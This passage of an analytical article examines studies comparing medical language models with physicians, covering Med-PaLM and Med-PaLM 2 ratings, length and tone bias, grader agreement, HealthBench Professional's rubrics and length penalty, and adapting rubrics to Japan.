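| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Possibly harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Missing important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Containing incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong or inapplicable for some demographic group | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Helpful, according to laypeople | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

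Med-PaLM matched the clinicians on agreement with scientific consensus and on possible harm. But about 26 of its 140 answers contained something incorrect or inappropriate, compared with two of the clinicians'. Only about eight of Med-PaLM's answers were rated possibly harmful, so the graders must have considered most of the faulty answers harmless.

The graders rated harm on a scale that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality designed for incidents during care. Singhal and colleagues call the ratings subjective estimates, because the graders had no particular reader or setting in mind. Singhal and colleagues add that physicians often disagree about how severe a harm is, even when they know what happened to the patient.

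### What 65 sample answers taught the model

Med-PaLM differs from Flan-PaLM only in a short prefix, which the team produced by a method they call *instruction prompt tuning*. A language model converts each piece of text in its prompt into a list of numbers. The prefix consists of extra lists that correspond to no words, and it comes before an ordinary written prompt with instructions and sometimes examples. The numbers in the prefix were random at first, and training adjusted them to make the sample answers more probable as the model's output, while the model itself stayed fixed. If the prefix has *p* lists of *e* numbers each, training changes *p* × *e* numbers instead of PaLM's 540 billion.

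Five clinicians in the US and the UK wrote the sample answers. The questions came from the same three collections as the test questions, but no question was in both sets. The clinicians discarded questions they felt unable to answer ideally, which left 65 examples.

Clinicians therefore wrote both the answers used to train the model and the answers it was compared with. As with the longer K-QA prompt, the 65 training answers can't contain much medicine, so they probably showed the model what kind of answer clinicians wanted. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give more detail. That would explain why omissions fell from 47.6% to 15.3% of answers while incorrect or inappropriate content rose slightly, from 16.1% to 18.7%.

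### Med-PaLM 2 and the pairwise test

Google announced Med-PaLM 2, based on the stronger PaLM 2, in March 2023. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) published the main results that May in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. This time the team fine-tuned the model itself on 193,000 exam questions and only 64 long-form examples, and weighted those 64 to make up a quarter of the training mixture.

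Physicians first rated Med-PaLM 2's answers to the same 140 questions individually, with three graders per answer. They judged 91.7% of the model's answers to be in line with consensus, compared with 92.1% of the physician-written answers, and 93.3% to be free of possible harm, compared with 92.9%. No important content was missing from 88.1% of the model's answers and 87.1% of the physicians'. The largest gap was in inaccurate or irrelevant information, which was absent from 97.1% of the physicians' answers and 90.0% of the model's. None of the differences between Med-PaLM 2 and the physicians was statistically significant, and the team considered the sample too small to detect differences of this size.

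They therefore switched to pairwise rating and a larger set of 1,066 questions. The graders came from a pool of 15 physicians, three of whom had written some of the answers but did not grade their own. Being chosen is better on the first four axes in the table below and worse on the other five.

| Which answer ... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
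| shows better reading comprehension? | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| shows better recall of knowledge? | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| shows better reasoning? | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
| omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| is more biased for a demographic group? | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| could cause more severe harm? | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
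| is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

Med-PaLM 2 came out ahead on eight of the nine axes. The 44.5% in the last row comes from comparing pairs of answers, so it isn't the share of physicians' answers that were dangerous. When graders rated answers to the 140 questions individually, they gave 97.1% of the physicians' answers and 95.5% of the model's a low likelihood of harm. Both results can be true, as in the example of the sprained ankle. Graders thought the physician had omitted more in 64% of pairs, so many of their votes on harm may have been about missing warnings in answers that were safe enough on their own.

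### Harder questions and better-qualified rivals

The team also wrote 240 *adversarial* questions, designed to draw out harmful or biased answers, on subjects such as suicide, drug use, medical misinformation and racial disparities in health. One question is why breast cancer kills proportionally more Black women than white women in the United States even though fewer Black women develop it. Graders rated the likelihood of harm as low for 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers, compared with 79.4% for Med-PaLM, and judged 76.9% to be in line with consensus, compared with 58.5%.

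Med-PaLM 2's consensus score was about 15 points lower on these questions than on the ordinary ones, so a model's apparent safety depends heavily on what people ask it. The published figures for these questions compare Med-PaLM 2 only with its predecessor. They show that it improved, but not whether a doctor would have done better.

The journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), adds a pilot with 20 questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford while caring for patients. For each question, a specialist in the relevant field and a generalist physician each wrote an answer, and Med-PaLM 2 wrote a third after searching the web and summarising what it found. Eleven generalists and one specialist ranked the three answers by usefulness.

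Specialist and generalist graders both preferred the specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. The specialists preferred the model's answers to the generalists' on 13 of 20 questions (65%), while the generalists liked the two about equally. Anyone who claims that doctors prefer a model's answers to doctors' answers should therefore specify which doctors wrote the answers and which judged them.

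### Ten headache specialists

The more recent *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) used headache specialists as both writers and graders. It compared summaries of research literature, such as an overview of treatments for cluster headache. This task differs from summarising a patient's record, for which a 2024 study of radiology reports and progress notes also used blind comparison.

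Ten headache specialists in the US and Canada each answered one question in 200–300 words, with about ten references. They had an average of 21.9 years of experience, and each had published at least three reviews. They wrote for clinicians and trainees, in the style of a short review article. The organisers told them not to use AI except to check grammar, and warned them that colleagues would judge their answers.

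Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions. Each model turned the question into a search of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and picked out the relevant abstracts. It then summarised each abstract and combined the summaries into an answer. The prompts, which a headache specialist had helped to refine on three other questions, asked for practical details such as doses.

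Each specialist then graded all four summaries for five questions written up by colleagues. That makes 200 evaluations, although there were only 40 different summaries, each with five graders. The study had seven axes:

- correctness, completeness and conciseness, each starting at 10 points, with one point off for every flaw
- usefulness, from 1 to 10
- the grader's favourite among the four summaries
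- a guess at which summary a human had written
- free comments

Graders checked each summary for nine kinds of flaw, such as fabricated citations or missing key references, and the paper counts these checks as 1,800 "annotated concepts". The grading took more than 120 hours, or about 36 minutes per evaluation.

| Average score | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
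| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The specialists' summaries were the favourites in 26 of 50 cases, with Sonnet's second. They scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's on all four measures and higher than Llama's on all but correctness. They did not differ significantly from Sonnet's on any measure, though the difference in usefulness came close (p = 0.057). This is weak evidence that Sonnet was as good as the specialists, because a study with ten summaries from each source can easily miss a real difference. The statistical tests also treat the 50 scores for each source as independent, although each summary received five of them. The models' summaries date from early 2025, so newer models might do better.

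Surprisingly, the specialists' summaries lost more points than Sonnet's for hallucinated or fabricated content. The most likely explanation is that some specialists relied on their own experience and gave no source, as the physician in Norman and colleagues' study did. Several graders noticed unreferenced statements that sounded like expert opinion, and some of them counted this in the summary's favour.

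### What the specialists valued

Graders picked out the human's summary in 32 of 50 cases (64%), whereas random guessing among four summaries would succeed 25% of the time. The blinding was therefore partial, although Lozano and colleagues conclude that clinicians cannot reliably tell human and model summaries apart. Some graders may have favoured a summary because they thought a colleague had written it. However, one grader who correctly identified the specialist's summary thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

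The graders' comments help explain why they chose the specialists' summaries as favourites more often than the scores would suggest. Graders valued a clear focus, an order that follows a clinician's reasoning, and judgement about what the evidence means for treatment. Eight of them mentioned expert opinion or judgement when explaining their guess about the author, and seven of the eight guessed correctly. Graders also wanted references to the major trials and current guidelines, and some complained about sources that were obscure or not in English.

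Two of the models' summaries included doses of migraine drugs that trials had tested but that doctors do not use. Scores for correctness can miss this problem, because a summary that reports such a dose accurately is faithful to its source but unhelpful to a doctor who has to write a prescription. Graders also noticed that models repeated mistakes from poor sources. A specialist would be more likely to leave out the dose or distrust the source.

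### How far doctors agree

Lozano and colleagues chose a single specialty partly because clinicians had agreed poorly in their earlier evaluations. They do not report how well the headache specialists agreed, although five of them scored each summary. The comments suggest that the specialists' preferences varied. One grader wanted fewer references for each statement, while another disliked paragraphs that relied on a single source. Graders gave conciseness as a reason equally often for right and wrong guesses about the author.

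Singhal and colleagues report very good agreement on the individual ratings of Med-PaLM 2, with a kappa above 0.8 on ten of twelve axes. They used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders choosing at random would use every label equally often. If two doctors choosing between two labels agree on 90% of statements, Randolph's kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Cohen's kappa for the same 90% could be as low as 0.44 if nearly all the statements get the same label, as in the earlier example of two doctors with 100 statements. Most of the answers in this study got the top rating, so the kappas were high partly because graders seldom found fault. The team did not assess agreement on the pairwise preferences, which are the better-known result.

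*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024), by the company Lavita AI and doctors and researchers at Dartmouth, contains 1,077 distinct questions that people had typed into Lavita's medical assistant. The team released the questions and the doctors' individual judgements, which earlier studies of this kind had kept private, so anyone can check how often the doctors agreed. Doctors compared answers from pairs of models and no physicians wrote answers of their own. There were four batches of 100 questions, with two doctors for each batch. They judged correctness, helpfulness, harmfulness, reasoning, efficiency (covering the essentials without padding) and bias. The prompt limited the models' answers to three sentences, which reduced the influence of length on their judgements.

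The doctors preferred the largest version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to GPT-4o on every criterion. Meditron3, a medical model based on a smaller version of Llama 3.1, was not clearly better than that version. But the doctors often disagreed with each other. In the first batch, the two doctors agreed on which answer posed the higher risk of harm for 51% of questions, when chance alone would give 38% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21). In the other batches, kappa was about 0.11, 0.15 and −0.06, which is little or no better than chance.

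In most disagreements, one doctor preferred an answer and the other called the pair a tie or thought both equally bad. The two chose opposite answers in only 5–7% of judgements. The doctors specialised in radiology and pathology, so general practitioners might have agreed more about the public's everyday questions. Even so, these figures are a reason to be cautious about pairwise verdicts on harm when only one doctor judged each pair.

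### Longer answers and a pleasant tone

Length is one reason to doubt that the Med-PaLM 2 results show the model's answers were safer than the physicians'. On the 140 questions, the model's answers had a median length of 794 characters, compared with 337.5 for the physicians'. The longest physician's answer was 615 characters, so more than half of the model's answers were longer than any physician's. Graders could probably have guessed who wrote many of the answers from length alone. As in K-QA, length also helps with completeness, whether or not a patient needs the extra facts. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have improved the model's ratings.

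Other studies have tried to measure the effect of length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions. *MeditronFO* (2026) looked separately at pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other. In these pairs, one model's win rate against its base model fell only slightly, from 89.1% to 85.8%, while another's fell from 59.0% to 45.5%, turning a win into a loss. Some of these checks used few pairs, and the graders in both studies were language models, which may react to length differently from doctors.

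The best evidence for the other side comes from *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians also preferred longer answers, with a median of 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. But when the analysis controlled for style, the ranking of the models barely changed (the correlation was 0.96) and length no longer had a clear effect. This is reassuring about comparisons between models whose answers differ in length by about 15%, but less so about Med-PaLM 2, whose answers were more than twice as long as the physicians'.

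Defenders can also argue that the extra length was useful. When asked about the best cure for typhoid, Med-PaLM answered in one sentence that there is no cure but that antibiotics can treat it. Med-PaLM 2 named the usual antibiotics, explained that the choice depends on factors such as pregnancy, and told the reader to finish the course. Graders preferred the longer answer on almost every axis, and most patients would too. An omitted warning can hurt someone, so a grader who penalises omissions isn't just rewarding length.

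Tone is harder to assess because the Med-PaLM studies did not rate it. Singhal and colleagues cite research in which evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions above physicians' for both quality and empathy. A kind, well-organised answer may be easier to follow, but it could also make graders more generous about the medical content. In MedArena, bold text and lists still had a significant effect on clinicians' preferences after the analysis controlled for other features.

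### Errors that graders miss

Without an answer key, graders have to rely on their own knowledge to recognise errors. Headache specialists noticed the impractical doses because they prescribe these drugs, but a doctor from another field could easily have missed them. Rubrics reduce this problem by listing what to look for, and HealthBench Professional applies them to both physicians' and models' answers.

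The headache study gives some reason to think that graders miss a larger share of the models' errors than of the humans', which would bias the comparison in the models' favor. Graders described the human errors as grammatical slips and missing words, such as "inhalation of 100%" without the word "oxygen". They more often faulted the models for misinterpreting the literature. A missing word is visible at once, but finding a misreading means opening the cited paper, so a hurried grader would catch more of the humans' mistakes than the models'.

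A single physician's reference answer can be wrong, which is a good reason to choose blind rating instead. Blind rating brings in a second clinician, and several graders per answer will catch more errors than one. But the raters' preferences don't measure accuracy, which would require checking each statement.

### Physicians in an unfamiliar format

The physicians in the Med-PaLM studies answered strangers' questions in writing, without seeing a patient or being able to ask questions. Their instructions included no examples of answers that graders would rate high or low, whereas Med-PaLM learned from 65 such examples and Med-PaLM 2 from a similar number. A doctor who hears "Is blood in phlegm serious?" would normally ask how much blood there was and whether the patient smoked. Singhal and colleagues note that for some questions, asking for more information may be better than listing every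 possible cause, but their test did not allow conversation.

In the headache study, experts wrote in a format they knew well, with a set length and a description of the readers, and their summaries were rated higher. This fits the idea that the format put the physicians at a disadvantage in the earlier studies, but it can't confirm it, because the subject, models and readers also differed.

In some respects, though, the conditions were generous to the physicians. They had unlimited time and access to reference materials, which few doctors have when they reply to a patient's message. They also chose to write briefly. If patients receive short written replies in practice, the comparison is relevant to them, but it gives little information about how safe a consultation with the same doctors would be.

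### Rare harms in small samples

The most serious errors may be too rare for these studies to detect. If a model gives a life-threatening answer to one question in 1,000, the chance that a test with 140 questions includes no such answer is 0.999^140, or 87%. With the 1,058 pairs that graders were able to compare in the larger Med-PaLM 2 test, the chance is still 35%. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions would give about 1,000 life-threatening answers.

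Another drawback of pairwise rating is that it records how often an answer loses but not by how much. A model could include slightly better warnings than the physician in 400 answers and recommend a fatal dose in one. It would still win by 400 to 1 on which answer is more likely to cause harm. The separate severity axis has the same problem, because it also records only which answer is worse.

Defenders of the method argue that physicians also make rare, serious mistakes, so a model should be judged on whether it makes more of them. In the Stanford pilot, specialists flagged potentially harmful elements in three of the model's 20 answers, two of the specialists' and one of the generalists'. Singhal and colleagues see no substantial difference between the three groups, but only a very large difference could have been detected with so few answers.

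Adversarial questions partly solve this problem because they focus on subjects where harm is more likely, so evaluators need fewer answers to find it. The team warns against treating its 240 questions as a comprehensive assessment of safety. A comparison with doctors would also need physicians' answers to the same questions, rated by the same graders.

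## HealthBench Professional: physicians' rubrics and physicians' own scores

HealthBench Professional, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2026, uses the same rubrics to score physicians' and models' answers to the same cases, a comparison that the Med-PaLM studies lacked. About a third of the cases come from doctors' deliberate attempts to make a model fail.

Each of the 525 cases is a conversation between a clinician and a model. It ends with a message from the clinician, and the system under test has to write the next reply. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for every case, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes when adding the benchmark to a wider set of medical tests. In 115 cases, the clinician sends a second message that refines the question, according to *MDIA* (2026), which tested a diagnostic system on the benchmark.

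### Picking 525 conversations out of 15,079

OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, describes how physicians produced the candidate conversations. Some used ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals, in their ordinary clinical, academic and research work. Others did *red teaming*, trying to provoke errors. The physician who held a conversation also wrote its rubric and rated the conversation from 1 to 7, with the lowest ratings marking the hardest cases. A second physician checked the realism, the difficulty and the rubric, and a final review settled anything still unclear, so at least three physicians worked on each case. The physicians numbered 190 and came from 50 countries.

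OpenAI kept about one candidate in 29 and over-represented the hard ones by a factor of about 3.5, which lowers all scores. Suppose a tenth of the candidates were hard, and a model scored 30 on those and 70 on the rest. It would average 66 on all the candidates, but 56 on a benchmark where 35% of the cases were hard.

### Points gained, points lost and the length penalty

HealthBench's formula adds the points for every criterion an answer meets, including any negative points, and divides the sum by the total positive points available. In HealthBench Professional, a criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to give a 74-year-old woman who has a bladder infection and takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The table shows an invented rubric for this question and two invented answers.

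| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, strengthens warfarin's effect | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Advises an extra clotting test within days | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about kidney function | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests a urine culture | +2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole without mentioning warfarin | −10 | Not met | Met |
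| **Total, out of 20** | | 16 | −4 |
| **Score** | | 80% | −20% |

Answer B makes two useful suggestions but scores below zero because its one mistake could cause serious bleeding. A model that gave these two answers would average 30 out of 100.

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points on the 100-point scale, and a shorter answer gains points at the same rate. If the two answers above averaged 3,000 characters, the penalty would be 2 × 1.47 = 2.94, and the score of 30 would fall to 27.1. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,863 characters, and the penalty lowered its score from 48.0 to 39.6.

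OpenAI derived the penalty rate by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings. OpenMFM reports that going from low to medium verbosity added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 unadjusted points. The penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points, which cancels nearly all of that gain, but it does little to discourage long answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the warfarin example, suggesting a urine culture earns 2 of 20 points, or 10 on the 100-point scale, enough to offset the penalty for about 3,400 extra characters. The rate is also an average for one company's models, and it reflects how much length raises a score without accounting for the time a busy doctor needs to read the answer.

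### Specialists at 43.7

Physicians with the relevant specialty answered each case to provide the human baseline. They had no time limit and could use the internet and medical databases, but not AI. They scored 43.7. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's latest model, scored 48.1, and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

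The specialists earned fewer than half the points on rubrics that other physicians had written, whereas K-QA's physicians would have scored 100% on their own benchmark.

That doesn't mean more than half of what they wrote was wrong, because most of the points on a rubric like the one above are for including something. A specialist who replied "Give nitrofurantoin and check her clotting again in three days" would score 6 out of 20, or 30%, although this is reasonable advice if the patient's kidneys work well. The specialist may have known about the other antibiotic and seen no reason to discuss a drug nobody was going to prescribe.

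OpenAI's results also depend heavily on the measure used. Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and OpenAI says that 99.6% of the responses were safe and accurate. The remaining 0.4% would be about 28 conversations. The same product scored 59.0 on the benchmark. Neither figure can replace the other, because the benchmark's cases are harder and its rubrics reward completeness, which a safe and accurate answer may lack.

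OpenMFM's breakdown by type of task covers 476 of the 525 cases.

| Type of task | Cases | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations about care | 256 | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 78 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All cases | 525 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians has almost no advantage over plain GPT-5.4 in consultations, where the doctor wants help with a diagnosis or treatment. About eight of the eleven points by which it leads come from writing tasks, such as notes and messages to patients. Both use the same underlying model, so the gain can't come from a model with more medical knowledge. ChatGPT for Clinicians also searches the medical literature, which may well help with research questions but seems less useful for laying out a referral letter. Instructions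 about format and content are a more likely cause. If so, the gain resembles the one GPT-4 made on K-QA when its prompt described what the physicians wanted.

The physicians' score of 32.1 on writing tasks probably has a similar explanation. Doctors write notes routinely, but each hospital has its own conventions, and these doctors had not seen the rubric used to grade their writing. The score is therefore weak evidence that specialists are worse at documentation than at literature searches.

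OpenMFM presents the baseline as a true human upper bound. Unlimited time makes the baseline generous, but a single doctor's answer is not the best people can do. Two specialists conferring would probably remember more, and a doctor who had seen a few sample rubrics would know how much detail to give. It would also help to have a second team of physicians write rubrics for the same cases without seeing the first set. If the specialists' answers missed different points on the two rubrics, the low score would mostly reflect disagreement about what belongs in an answer. If they missed the same important points on both, the answers would have real gaps.

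### Cases that are hard for one company's models

The physicians rated difficulty while working with OpenAI's models, and OpenMFM warns that this may distort comparisons with other systems. The distortion can favor either OpenAI's models or the other systems.

Suppose models A and B each fail 10 of 100 questions and have only one failure in common. They are equally good, but a benchmark made up of the ten questions that A failed would score A at 0 and B at 90. HealthBench Professional is much less extreme because it also includes ordinary cases, but it is biased in the same direction, against the OpenAI models that the physicians used and in favour of everyone else, including the specialists. By this reasoning, GPT-5.4's lead over the physicians is, if anything, too small.

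OpenMFM's figures fit this. On typical cases from ordinary use, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians scored 55.7. On difficult cases from ordinary use, their scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). "Difficult" here means difficult for an OpenAI model, so the model's advantage would shrink on these cases even if they were no harder than the others for a doctor. Specialists may do as well as the model when the medicine is hard, but this result doesn't establish that.

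The same bias affects comparisons between OpenAI's older and newer models. A new model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will do better on cases its predecessor failed. This may explain some of the progress on the benchmark since April.

The rubrics may bias scores in the opposite direction. Physicians wrote them after a conversation with an OpenAI model, so they had its habits and mistakes in mind and would naturally have deducted points for the errors they had seen. A rival model's typical errors are less likely to be on the list, in which case they would not lower its score, but its good ideas might not earn points either. Choosing the hard cases with models from several companies would reduce both problems.

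### Scores from late 2026

The next table gives the scores of OpenAI's models without tools or a special workspace. The first four rows come from the company's documentation for GPT-5.5 and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Only the length-adjusted column is comparable with the physicians' score of 43.7.

| Model | Length-adjusted score | Unadjusted score | Average length in characters |
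|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 3,616 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 | 48.0 | 4,863 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 3,308 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 |

By September 2026, a general model without the clinicians' workspace had scored higher than the 59.0 that GPT-5.4 reached inside it, and 21 points higher than the specialists. Astra's answers were slightly shorter than Sol's, so the gain did not come from length. The length adjustment matters most for GPT-5.1, which falls below the physicians. If the specialists wrote fewer than 2,000 characters on average, as doctors in earlier studies did, the adjustment would have raised their score. At 1,000 characters, for example, 2.9 of their 43.7 points would come from the adjustment.

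OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives length-adjusted scores for competitors: 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused a request, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 instead, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's performance.

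Small gaps between these scores mean little. The announcement listed Astra's score as 63.4, but OpenAI later raised it to 64.7 after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. That correction is three times as large as the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The circularity objection

OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and supplied the model that the physicians talked to. It also uses its own model as the grader and competes for the top score. *MDIA* warns of a conflict of interest when a benchmark's provider also sells models, and says the results cannot replace doctor-led clinical trials.

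Circularity is a separate problem and could arise even if everyone involved were scrupulous. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria that researchers use to find where the models still need work. If OpenAI improves its models until they satisfy these criteria, and then tests them on rubrics from physicians it recruited in much the same way, a high score shows that the models have learned what those physicians like, which might not be what other doctors want. The specialists in the baseline had no comparable preparation.

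The objection also bears on a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two AI tools made for clinicians. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises the results. In the part of the study that used open-ended conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier benchmark, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026) recounts the heated debate that the study set off.

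GPT led Gemini by almost nine points on HealthBench, which OpenAI made, but Gemini came first on licensing-exam questions, which OpenAI did not write, with 97.4%. HealthBench may favour OpenAI's models, or GPT may simply be better at conversations than at exams. GPT's 88.0% is also far above the 55.4 to 64.2 that OpenAI reports, before length adjustment, for its GPT-5 models on the full HealthBench. The study presumably used other cases or another way of scoring, so its percentages shouldn't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

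OpenAI made HealthBench, which might explain why GPT came first on it, but can't easily explain the study's main finding that general models beat the clinical tools. Gemini and Claude, which don't come from OpenAI, also beat both tools on HealthBench by more than 14 points. All three general models also beat both tools on two tests with different authors. One used exam questions, on which OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, and the other used real questions from physicians.

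HealthBench Professional's own results support a similar conclusion. OpenAI designed, ran and graded the test, but Claude Fable 5 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so any advantage for OpenAI's model was too small to stop a strong rival from matching it. The cases and rubrics are public, so anyone can use another company's model to repeat the grading. But removing the influence of the physicians who wrote the rubrics would require doctors with no connection to OpenAI to write new ones.

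### How often physicians split over a criterion

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional over the original HealthBench, partly because it believes the older test is approaching a "noise ceiling", beyond which inconsistent grading hides further improvement. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7 and 58.3 on the older test after length adjustment, but they are more than 18 points apart on HealthBench Professional.

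Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyze the inconsistency among physicians in detail in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They used data from a check on HealthBench's grading, in which physicians read a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and marked whether the response met the criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, response and criterion. Almost all cases had exactly two graders.

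The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two doctors labelling at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 1 − 22.5/35.4 = 0.36, which is modest for a yes-or-no question about a text that both doctors have just read.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the labels among its possible sources:

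- The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4%. Few doctors were consistently strict or lenient, and discarding the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.
- The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because models meet some criteria more often than others. It explained much less about disagreement: between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether the doctors split.
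- The remaining 81.8% depended on neither.

They interpret the remaining 81.8% as inconsistency in judging particular cases, either because doctors react differently to the same case or because one doctor would judge it differently on another day. This overstates the inconsistency. Their calculation has no separate term for the response, so if both doctors agree that one response mentions bleeding and another doesn't, that difference is also counted in the 81.8%. This can be roughly corrected using the published figures. For yes-or-no labels, the variance from disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of graders split, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of it, and a little over a quarter of the 81.8% consists of real differences between responses that the doctors agreed on. Disagreement over individual cases is still by far the largest source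 of variation.

Its causes are hard to find. Response length didn't help to explain it, and neither did medical specialty, since no two of the 26 specialties differed significantly. The clearest result concerns uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether they contained uncertainty that more information could resolve, such as missing context or ambiguous wording, or only uncertainty inherent in the medicine.

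| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Graders split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Inherent medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are 0.280/0.720 = 0.39 when information is missing and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 when nothing is uncertain. The ratio of the two is 2.55 (the paper's figure, from unrounded data). For inherent uncertainty, the ratio is 1.01.

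Unclear evidence need not make graders disagree, because they did not have to decide which treatment was best. If trials of a drug conflict, two doctors with opposite preferences can still agree that a response should mention it. But if a patient writes only "my blood pressure is 150, should I worry?", one grader may imagine a healthy 70-year-old and another a pregnant woman, and they will want different things from the response.

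A benchmark could therefore reduce disagreement by giving the patient's age, medicines and history. The reduction would probably be small, because the three categories together explain only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagree. Adding information would also make the test less realistic, since people leave out important facts and a good response asks for them.

In the analysis, doctors judged whether responses met 34 general criteria that HealthBench had already fixed. Nobody asked them whether these were the right criteria or which others they would have added, so the analysis doesn't show how much doctors agree on the criteria themselves. This is a large gap for HealthBench Professional because the specialists' score of 43.7 depends heavily on which criteria are chosen, and doctors may disagree about that even more than about whether a response meets a given criterion.

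### Moving rubrics to Japan

Rubrics also reflect the health system in which their writers work. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well HealthBench's rubrics apply in Japan by adapting 79 of its consultations with patients and other laypeople. GPT-5.5 first translated the conversations and criteria, then drafted changes to fit Japanese medicines, guidelines, insurance and emergency services. A specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted each draft, two other physicians reviewed the result, and a final review settled the unresolved points. The adapted version has 1,022 criteria. To compare it with the plain translation, the team tested 18 models on both.

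Judging by the ranking alone, translation seems to have been enough. Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are, was 0.817, so about 91% of model pairs kept their order with the adapted version. The average score rose by just 2.7 points.

The individual verdicts were less stable. In 44 cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so Hisada and colleagues could grade the same responses with both sets of criteria. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed, and for 25.5% of the criteria the team had adapted specifically to Japan. Some of this is noise from the grader, a language model, which also changed its verdict on 7.3% of the criteria whose text was identical.

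One case was a consultation about sudden chest pain, with an original rubric from Brazil. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. It scored 51% with the translated rubric and 84% with the adapted one. The translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and deducted points for not suggesting aspirin. None of the 54 responses from the 18 models met the translated version of the 9-point criterion about calling an ambulance, while 48 met the adapted version.

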